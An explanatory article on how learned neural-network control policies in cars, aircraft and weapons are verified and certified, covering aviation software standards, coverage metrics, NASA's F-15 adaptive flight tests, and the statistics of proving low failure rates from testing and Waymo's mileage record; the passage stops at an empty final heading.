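# Assuring learned control policies in safety-critical vehicles and weapons

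## What is a learned control policy, and why can it not be checked like ordinary software?

A learned control policy is a program that steers a vehicle, aircraft or other machine and whose numerical settings come from training rather than from an engineer's calculations. It takes in observations, such as a camera image or an airspeed, and outputs control actions, such as a steering angle. The program is nearly always a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the network's coefficients, called parameters, until the outputs serve the purpose. Developers put such policies into cars, drones, aircraft and weapons. Regulators, test pilots and armed forces then have to decide whether to trust them, but their methods for deciding were developed for software that people wrote line by line, and depend on that fact more than is obvious.

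### The control loop

Any control system, learned or not, runs in a circle. Sensors measure the vehicle, the policy turns the measurements into a command, and actuators (the steering motor, the brakes, the movable surfaces of a wing) carry the command out. The vehicle responds, and the sensors measure it again. Control engineers call the physical thing under control the plant. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the European particle-physics laboratory, write one turn of the circle as three equations:

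x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t)

y(t) = h(x(t), t)

u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t)

The state x describes everything relevant about the plant at a given moment, and f describes how that state changes. The sensors, h, produce a measurement y. The policy κ compares y with a target r and computes the action u. A neural network can serve as κ. The policy and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the policy observes next. Small errors therefore matter in a way they do not for a program that sorts photographs. At 20 metres per second, a steering error of one degree, held for two seconds, carries a car more than five metres sideways.

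Lane keeping makes a good worked example because the hand-written version is so short. Suppose the car is e metres to one side of the lane's centre and points ψ radians away from the lane's direction. A classical law sets the angle δ of the front wheels as

δ = −k₁e − k₂ψ

The two constants are gains. The gain k₁ fixes how hard the car steers back for each metre of offset, and k₂ how hard it straightens up for each radian of heading error. For a car with wheelbase L at constant speed v, and for small angles, the plant obeys e′ = vψ and ψ′ = vδ/L, where the dash means rate of change. Substituting the steering law gives

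e″ + (vk₂/L)e′ + (v²k₁/L)e = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with a damper. The gain k₁ acts as the spring and k₂ as the damper, and the damping ratio is k₂/(2√(k₁L)). With L = 2.5 metres, k₁ = 0.01 and k₂ = 0.32, the ratio is about 1, and the car returns to the centre without crossing it. With k₂ at 0.1, the ratio drops to 0.32, and a car that starts one metre off swings about 35 centimetres past the centre. If both gains are positive, the car eventually settles, and an engineer can prove this in half a page.

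A small neural network can do the same job with the same two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This network has 4,288 weights and 129 biases. None of these numbers corresponds to the spring or the damper. How stiffly the car steers back depends on nearly all of them together, and it can differ from one position in the lane to the next. Different lists of weights can also produce exactly the same driving, as happens when the neurons within a hidden layer are renumbered. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a NASA paper on controllers that learn in flight, concludes that nobody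 can know the "correct" values of the weights, so nobody can check the weights against them. A network that reads a camera image may well have millions of parameters, compared with 4,417 here.

### Where the parameters come from

Two families of training method supply most learned policies. In imitation learning, a developer records what an expert did in many situations and looks for parameters θ that make the policy π do likewise. The usual measure of failure is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's action a in response to each observation o:

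loss(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The expert can be a human driver or a slower program. Fink and colleagues report that a project at CERN trained a network to approximate a cooling tower's model predictive controller (a program that solves an optimisation problem at every step).

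A policy trained by imitation can compound its own errors, because its actions affect what it observes next. Expert drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car near the edge. Once the learned policy drifts there, it receives observations it has hardly trained on, makes larger errors, and may drift further.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the expected total,

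J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ]

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. For lane keeping the reward might be −e² − 0.1δ², which penalises being off centre and, more mildly, sharp steering. Nothing in that sum forbids the car to leave the lane. Leaving merely costs points, and a policy that does so once in a hundred thousand drives scores almost exactly as well as one that never does. Imitation has the same gap, since an average over recordings barely registers one terrible answer.

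Most developers freeze the parameters once training ends. A few systems keep learning in operation, which makes assurance even harder. The oldest flight evidence comes from one of these systems.

### Kinds of guarantee

People who ask whether a policy is "safe" may mean any of several things. One is that the car never enters a bad state, so x(t) stays in a safe set S for every t. Another is stability, meaning that a small disturbance causes only a small deviation, which in the stronger version also dies away. A third is that the car reaches a goal set G, so x(t) lies in G at some time before a deadline. Any of these can also be required only with a stated probability, for instance that the car stays in its lane for an hour with probability at least 0.9999.

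A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A parked car never leaves its lane, but it doesn't reach its destination either. The lane keeper with weak damping is stable, but it overshoots by 35 centimetres, so it would hit a barrier 30 centimetres beyond the centre of its path. In an industrial cooling example from Fink and colleagues, the functional requirement is that the temperature should settle around 30 °C, and the safety requirement is that it must never pass 60 °C. Different specialists tend to write these two kinds of requirement, in different technical languages. The review describes a process in which a safety engineer states the hazard, a control engineer turns it into bounds on physical quantities, and a specialist in formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving things about programs) encodes those bounds as logic. They misunderstand each other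 often enough that they usually have to repeat the process several times.

Every such guarantee also holds only relative to a specification, a plant model and an operational domain. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a proof that the car stays between two lines is worthless if the lines are in the wrong place. Rushby notes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides on how aviation treats classical controllers, that a model of an airplane leaves out any particular airplane's rivets, dents, paint, surface dirt and the way its load sits. Engineers cover such differences with margins, by showing that the controller would still work if the plant differed somewhat from the model. The half-page proof above assumed that tyres do not slip and that the steering responds instantly, so it does not apply on ice. The operational domain is the range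 of conditions that the evidence is claimed to cover, such as dry motorways in daylight between 60 and 130 kilometres an hour.

Proving a property of the network alone does not generally prove a property of the whole control loop. For example, a proof that the steering angle stays within a certain range whenever the inputs lie in a given range covers only a single step, but whether the car ever leaves the lane depends on the whole sequence of states.

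### Verification, validation and certification

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) uses two old slogans: verification means building the product right, and validation means building the right product. For the lane keeper, verification means checking whether the code computes −k₁e − k₂ψ with the gains in the design document, and validation means checking whether a car with that control law does what its passengers need. According to Jacklin, software most often fails validation because the requirements were incomplete or badly defined, and developers can verify a program perfectly against such requirements.

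In aviation, certification means that an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officially accepts the evidence. Computer scientists use the word differently. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines certification as a mathematical proof that an individual decision of a network is correct. A network described as certified in a research paper may therefore never have been reviewed by a regulator.

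### How aviation assures ordinary software

The benchmark for conventional flight software is DO-178C, a guidance document from the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Formally, following it is one way to satisfy the authorities, but Jacklin wrote of its predecessor, DO-178B, that industry treated the guidance as binding because the FAA allowed alternatives without defining any. DO-178C describes the work that must accompany the code, without prescribing an algorithm or setting a tolerable number of bugs. It requires more work when a failure could do more harm, across five levels from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic).

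Engineers derive high-level software requirements from those of the aircraft system, refine them into low-level requirements, and write code to match. They record the links in both directions, so that every requirement leads to code and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. Reviewers check each layer against the one above. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) states that high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to standards and be traceable, and that the algorithms must be accurate. Each requirement needs test cases for normal operation and for abnormal inputs, as Chen explains, and each test case must trace to a requirement.

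Engineers then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the requirement-based tests exercised. If no test reached a part, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. The coverage required depends on the level. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), the tests must run every statement at Level C, must also take every decision both ways at Level B, and must reach modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. Level D requires no structural coverage analysis.

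MC/DC requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the lane keeper switches on only if the camera detects the lane, the speed is above 60, and the driver is not steering. These conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions hold and the system engages. In each of the other three, a different condition fails while the other two hold, and the system stays off. The reduction grows with the number of conditions. LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, gives an example with six conditions, where MC/DC needs 7 tests instead of the 64 needed to cover every combination. NASA's software handbook also requires 100 percent MC/DC coverage for safety-critical code, on the grounds that testing should leave no blind spots.

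This logic is sound for hand-written code. A programmer writes a branch because some situation needs different treatment, so the branches roughly correspond to the situations the programmer thought about. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) likewise observes that each condition in a conditional statement describes a scenario, which is a natural division of the input space.

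### What happens to each step with a network

The first thing lost with a learned policy is traceability from requirements to implementation. A reviewer can trace the requirement "the car shall return to the centre without overshoot" to the value of k₂, but not to weight number 2,013. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes this problem in wording from *CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper adds that a network has no low-level design in the usual sense, because the training process and the weights replace the source code, and the requirements document specifies neither.

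The same paper also attributes the difficulty to non-determinism, but that argument applies to language models, which pick words at random and so can answer the same question differently each time. A control network with frozen weights returns the same steering angle whenever it receives the same input, so its tests are repeatable. However, there is no basis for expecting a similar angle for a neighbouring input that nobody has tested.

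Jacklin went through 25 items of DO-178B and marked only six as harder for software that learns: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life-cycle data and the certification plan. Traceability documents are not on his list. He argued that a developer can always produce the required documents, but the guidance gives no way to measure whether they are adequate, and with no certified precedent neither the applicant nor the FAA can judge. So a network can get through much of the paperwork without anyone learning much about how it will behave.

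Review has a similar limit. An inspector can read the matrix multiplication routine and confirm that it is correct. Mackall and colleagues note that code verification pertains to the network's software rather than its training, and that ordinary methods are enough for it. But the lane keeper's behaviour at 40 centimetres off centre depends on 4,417 numbers that a reader cannot interpret.

Structural coverage also fails, but because a network passes it too easily. The code is a few nested loops, and a single test drive executes every statement. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the network contains no branches, so full MC/DC is trivial to achieve. With ReLU, each neuron can be treated as a decision that is either on or off. A handful of tests may be enough to switch each of the 128 neurons both ways, but on paper there are 2¹²⁸ combinations to cover, about 3 × 10³⁸, although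 with only two inputs most can never occur. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* describes classical MC/DC as trivial for tanh and intractable for ReLU. The deeper problem, according to *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is that a network's flow of control does not represent the knowledge it gained in training. Coverage is meaningful for hand-written code because the code itself distinguishes the situations the program must handle, which a network's code does not do.

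Learned policies are also harder to recheck after a repair. A programmer who finds that the classical law steers too sharply at low speed changes one line, and the team retests whatever that line affects. The usual repair for a network is to add training data and train it again, which can alter every parameter. Strictly speaking, the result is a different program from the one for which the earlier evidence was collected. Retraining may remove the low-speed fault but slightly change the policy's behaviour at high speed, and the team has no record of dependencies to show where to look for such changes.

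Engineers can make a deterministic argument in one kind of case, where they have the correct answer for every point on a grid of inputs and the grid is small enough to check in full. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares a network with lookup tables that contain these answers. The method checks the entire grid and stores every deviation, so the network's errors at those points are known rather than estimated. This is stronger evidence than a finite sample of tests, and the paper matches it to a list of objectives in the European agency's guidance for machine learning. A policy that steers from camera images has no such table, and its possible inputs are too numerous to check in full.

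### Neuron coverage and interpretability

Because code coverage reveals little about a neural network, researchers have tried measuring coverage of its neurons. The simplest measure is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposed adapting MC/DC by requiring tests to show that changes in one layer's neurons independently affect neurons in the next.

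Measurements suggest that plain neuron coverage is a weak check on how thorough testing has been. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) ran standard test sets through several networks, among them image classifiers and Tiny TaxiNet, a small network for aircraft taxiing. Plain neuron coverage was above 67 percent on every model and 100 percent on two, including the most complex one in the study. On one classifier, it reached its maximum after a tenth of the test set, so the rest did not raise the score. The variants modelled on MC/DC were harder to satisfy. Low scores were somewhat informative on Tiny TaxiNet, where they suggested that the simulated test images had left parts of the network's behaviour untried.

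It seems about right to treat a low neuron coverage score as a reason to collect more tests, but not to treat a high score as a reason to stop. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* explains that nobody can enforce what an individual neuron means, and engineers can only guess at it afterwards, so exercising every neuron does not correspond to testing any particular set of road situations. It proposes measuring coverage over the data instead, which at least refers to conditions that an engineer can name.

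Interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes and why, has a similar limit. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision. Integrated gradients, for example, starts from a neutral input such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. Applied to a lane keeper, this could usefully reveal that the network steers by a guard rail rather than by the lane markings. But these common methods are heuristics, and a small change in the input can change the explanation. The same survey describes a stricter method, which finds a set of input features and proves that they guarantee the decision whatever the other features do within a stated range. Each proof still covers only one decision.

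Recent work on critical systems has put more emphasis on proving properties of a system's behaviour than on examining its internal workings. Fink and colleagues note that newer standards for machine learning recommend formal methods for high-risk uses, while IEC 61511, the main safety standard for process plants, still does not address neural networks in safety functions. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published from 2020 to mid-2025, selected from 916 search results across four digital libraries, and excludes explainability from its scope. It finds that formal methods give assurances that testing cannot, but that they are hard to apply to large models and that few of the studies tried them on real systems.

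### NASA's neural flight controls on the F-15

NASA ran into most of these difficulties two decades ago. In its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, it put neural networks into the controls of a heavily modified F-15, hoping they would help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. From the start, NASA aimed both to fly such software and to work out how to verify it.

In their 2002 report, Mackall and colleagues concentrated on networks that learn before flight and then stay fixed. For one such network, which reproduced aerodynamic data, they advised engineers to confirm that loading it into the aircraft does not alter its weights, compare its outputs with valid ranges, and look for unexpected jumps between the wind-tunnel data points. They gave only partial advice for networks that continue to learn in flight, and referred to research under way.

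The 2006 flights used that harder kind. A conventional controller computed control-surface movements from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections. Their weights kept changing as long as the aircraft's response differed noticeably from the intended response. Two pilots flew formation and tracking exercises with simulated failures, such as a tail surface frozen in place, and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

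*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports mixed results. After a failure that made the aircraft less stable in pitch, one pilot found that the networks removed a tendency to oscillate and restored the feel of the healthy aircraft. With the tail surface frozen two degrees from its normal position, the other pilot's rating for precise tracking in pitch worsened from 2.5 without the networks to 6 with them. In general, the networks reduced some of the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll after a tail failure but made the aircraft more prone to oscillations in pitch. In one exercise the handling improved markedly after about 30 seconds, as the networks' weights changed, so a rating taken at the start described a different controller from the one the pilot had at the end.

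Two of the programme's lessons bear directly on assurance. First, the failures in pitch stability were milder in flight than in simulation, so the benefit was smaller than predicted. Second, the design needed extensive tuning, often in the piloted simulator, to work across the flight envelope. Bomben and colleagues remark that this tuning contradicts the promise of robustness to an unforeseen failure, since the designers had tuned the system against the failures they foresaw.

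*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how NASA checked that an aircraft with neural networks in its flight controls was safe to fly. Much of the process would be familiar to avionics engineers. The team wrote requirements as "shall" statements, scripted a test for each, had a conductor and a witness mark it pass or fail, measured path coverage, and filed discrepancy reports. They also had a proof that the tracking errors and the networks' weights would stay bounded. None of this convinced them that the networks could never issue a wild command, so they planned for one. In simulation, a sudden full-scale pitch command from the network computer tripped the existing monitor at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. A new limiter, which restrained commands that kept moving quickly in one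 direction, held the peak to about 2.3 g. The flights' safety depended largely on that limiter and on an automatic return to the conventional controls.

Jacklin's paper, published two years after the flights, reads like the wider programme's conclusion. As of 2008, the FAA had certified no flight controller that learns in operation. The stability proofs relied on a model of the aircraft, but damage changes the aircraft. They also did not show how fast the controller would learn. Jacklin saw two ways to close the certification gap. Engineers could narrow the task until they could specify and test it properly, or they could fly the controller with tools that monitor it continuously. Freezing a policy's weights removes the question of whether learning converges in flight, but the difficulty with requirements and test cases remains.

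### Learned policies in current vehicles and aircraft

The scale of learned control has changed since the F-15. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving software, from early 2024, described a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Learned policies have also flown mock dogfights on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard. Much smaller networks can replace the large tables of advice in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are a popular test case for mathematical proof because they take only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft. Most of the evidence so far about networks that drive from video comes from observing how they drive.

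## How much testing would show that a learned policy is safe?

A policy that rarely fails will usually pass a short test, so a test record with no failures doesn't rule out a nonzero failure rate. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record. This method suits learned policies well because it requires no knowledge of how the network works, but the tests must resemble real use.

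### The bound from failure-free trials

Suppose that a policy fails in any one trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

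The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The result is known as the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate.

If an armed force fires a weapon with a learned policy 30 times and sees no failures, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 9.5 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. The record is therefore compatible with a weapon that fails almost one time in ten. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 firings without a failure. A single failure among the original 30 would raise the limit to about 15 percent.

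*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. At 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

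A record without any deaths is also the case that requires the least driving. To measure a fatality rate to within 20 percent, a tester must observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than people takes even more driving if the test must have an 80 percent chance (its "power") of detecting a real improvement of that size. Kalra and Paddock's results, in miles, are:

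| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures seen | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them. The table shows that a test fleet could drive enough miles to measure crash and injury rates.

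### One failure in a billion hours

The safety target most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets it, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even if the target is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target formally excludes software faults, but they argue that software should also have numerical targets where engineers treat every other risk numerically.

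Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around the limit. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

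Butler and Finelli then asked whether debugging could help. Reliability growth models track the failure rate as engineers find and repair faults, and extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and the tester must also check each answer. Even for a system with one input a minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed, they calculated that finding the last necessary bug would take 42 years.

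Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth finding. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

They also express the limit in a form that is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

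R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also pass without failure. For the same chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion.

Both papers concern hand-written software, but their arithmetic doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so it applies equally to a network. If anything, safety is harder to show for a network, because its developer has less of the other evidence that might make up for insufficient testing.

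### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian statistics offers a way to count that other evidence. Before the test, the assessor draws up a probability curve, called the prior, showing how likely they believe each possible failure rate to be, and then updates it with the results. But nobody can honestly specify a whole curve for a rate of around one in 100 million, and when the test produces few or no failures, the shape of the prior largely determines the answer.

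Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. It is enough to state a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε, along with a floor below which no real vehicle could go. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no failures in n miles, the worst prior puts weight θ exactly at the goal and all the rest just above the rate p that the assessor hopes to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then

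θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In their example, p is the human fatality rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95 percent, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts at 10 percent needs 476 million, because the road test has to multiply the odds by 171 to reach 19:1, rather than roughly double them from 9:1.

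The saving in miles comes entirely from the prior, so the dispute is over what could justify setting it at 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini had already considered one candidate, a developer's track record. If n earlier products all met their targets and the assessor starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 percent, but no car maker has eight driverless systems known to be a hundred times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems that contain no learned parts and that engineers can verify conventionally, but they still call supporting strong enough priors an unsolved problem.

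The method also requires a lot of driving after a failure. With one death and the same 90 percent prior, showing a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard uniform prior. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is lower than the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it is.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) later extended this work to the level of detail in the log. They consider a monitor that decides whether to let a planned manoeuvre go ahead. Their example log has 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A coarser log would show only four failures, which could be anything from four needless brakings to four missed hazards, with very different implications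 for safety. They show that an assessor who tries to use the coarse log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### Finding rare failures faster

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers try to spend their time on the eventful ones. Importance sampling does this without losing track of the true rate. Suppose that a dangerous cut-in, where another car swerves in close ahead, happens in one of every 10,000 kilometres of ordinary traffic, and that the policy crashes in one cut-in out of 100. The crash rate is then one per million kilometres, and a tester would need 100 million kilometres to see about 100 crashes. A simulator can make the cut-in happen in one kilometre out of ten instead. To compensate, the tester counts each crash as only a thousandth of a crash, the ratio of the true frequency to the artificial one:

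weight = p(cut-in)/q(cut-in) = 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001

After 100,000 kilometres, the simulator has produced about 100 crashes, which together count as 0.1 of a crash. The estimate is again one crash per million kilometres, but with a thousandth of the driving.

However, the weights must be right. If cut-ins are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also finds failures faster only for the kinds of danger that testers thought to make more frequent. If a policy mistakes a wet road for open sky, for example, they will discover this no sooner than in ordinary testing.

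Adaptive stress testing drops the estimate of the rate and searches for failures directly. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, which for the lane keeper might be gusts of wind and errors in the measured position. It receives a large reward if the run ends in a failure and loses points for each improbable disturbance, so it looks for the likeliest sequence that ends badly:

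maximise Σ log P(disturbanceₜ), subject to the run ending in failure

Engineers get a concrete scenario to study. If the search finds nothing, they learn rather little, since the search may simply have been poor.

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023) combined learned adversaries with an unbiased estimate. Feng and colleagues used records of real driving to train the surrounding cars in a simulation to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving carries no information about crashes. Their method is called "dense" because it cuts the uncritical moments out of the training data and joins the critical ones together. They then used weights of the kind described above to convert the results back to natural traffic. They tested a real automated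 vehicle on a highway track and an urban track while software fed it simulated traffic. The evaluation ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than it would in natural traffic. That speed-up would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000, provided that the model of natural traffic holds for the rarest and worst encounters as well as the common ones.

A tester can also learn more from each run by measuring how close it came to failing. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) expresses driving rules as formulas that give each run a score, positive if the run obeyed the rule with room to spare and negative if it broke the rule. Sakano and colleagues scored 100 runs of a learned driving policy in a racing game and used the worst and average scores to decide what to retrain. The scores reveal near misses that a pass-or-fail result would not show. But 100 runs is still a small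 sample. Even if none had broken a rule, the true violation rate could be as high as one in 33 runs by the rule of three, and *ROVER* leaves rare events out of scope.

### When simulator results carry over

A simulated mile counts as evidence about the road only to the extent that the simulator would fail the policy wherever the road would. The chance of failure in a real scenario can be no greater than the sum of two parts:

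P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure, simulated success)

A policy's real failure rate is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the rate at which it passes in simulation but fails in reality. Millions of simulated runs without a failure can put a very low limit on the first rate. Testers can measure the second only by running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. By the rule of three, 1,000 matched pairs without a disagreement still leave a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 0.3 percent per scenario. Simulation therefore cannot support a claim of one failure in a million scenarios, however many runs it includes, unless there is independent reason to trust the simulator that far. Simulation is much better at rejecting policies, since engineers can check a suspected failure with one real test.

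How well a simulator matches reality depends on what the policy takes in and what the vehicle does. Distance and bearing inputs are easier to simulate than camera images, for which the simulator must reproduce glare, dirt and worn paint. Simulated vehicle dynamics are most reliable within the range that engineers have measured, and failures tend to take a vehicle outside it. NASA's F-15 team, for example, found that simulated tail failures were milder in flight than in the simulator. Other road users are even harder to simulate because they react to the car. Putting the real vehicle on a track with simulated traffic, as Feng and colleagues did, at least removes the need to model its tyres and brakes.

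Some evidence suggests that improvements carry over to physical machines, at least in direction. After Sakano and colleagues retrained a policy for a small wheeled robot, the physical robot's compliance with their rule for smooth movement rose by 27 percent. Such a result is more useful for comparing two policies than for estimating an absolute failure rate.

Simulators are also used to analyze real driving. If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, no one knows whether the braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other drivers might have responded, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model used.

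Statistical methods for deciding how much testing is enough are still at an early stage. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares testing by selected scenarios with testing by accumulated miles and finds that neither is always better. It calls its own method for aligning simulated and real results a first step.

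### The driverless mileage record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its fleet had driven more than 270 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, which is nearly the minimum Kalra and Paddock calculated. The fleet drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles, so the fleet now adds about 50 million a quarter. Most of the miles came from operating the service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release.

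Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash regardless of fault. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury, or 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports 95 percent fewer, or 55. Those figures imply about 58 expected crashes and about three actual ones. Because a count that small can vary a lot by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent even if the human benchmark were exact, though 85 percent would still be a large reduction.

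The company calculates these figures itself, so outside analysis matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Driverless companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers never would, so the researchers reviewed each case and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted only 22 percent of 736 reports, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The Waymo cars' rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than that of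 human drivers.

The independent study's injury results closely match Waymo's, which is probably the best reason to believe the general finding. The study also found large differences between cities. The overall crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco and 4 percent above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

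It is still unresolved whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on the news site tucson.com, cites federal records that list one death between June 2025 and May 2026, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then hit by another vehicle. Those records cover a single year, so the full count could be higher. Even if that were the only death, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have a record that good or better about one time in five. With one death instead of none, the 95 percent upper limit rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure. With no further deaths, the limit would drop below the human figure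 only at about 435 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for this fleet because it includes rural roads and motorways. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, but a strong result for the whole category does not establish the rate for deaths alone.

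### When the conditions change

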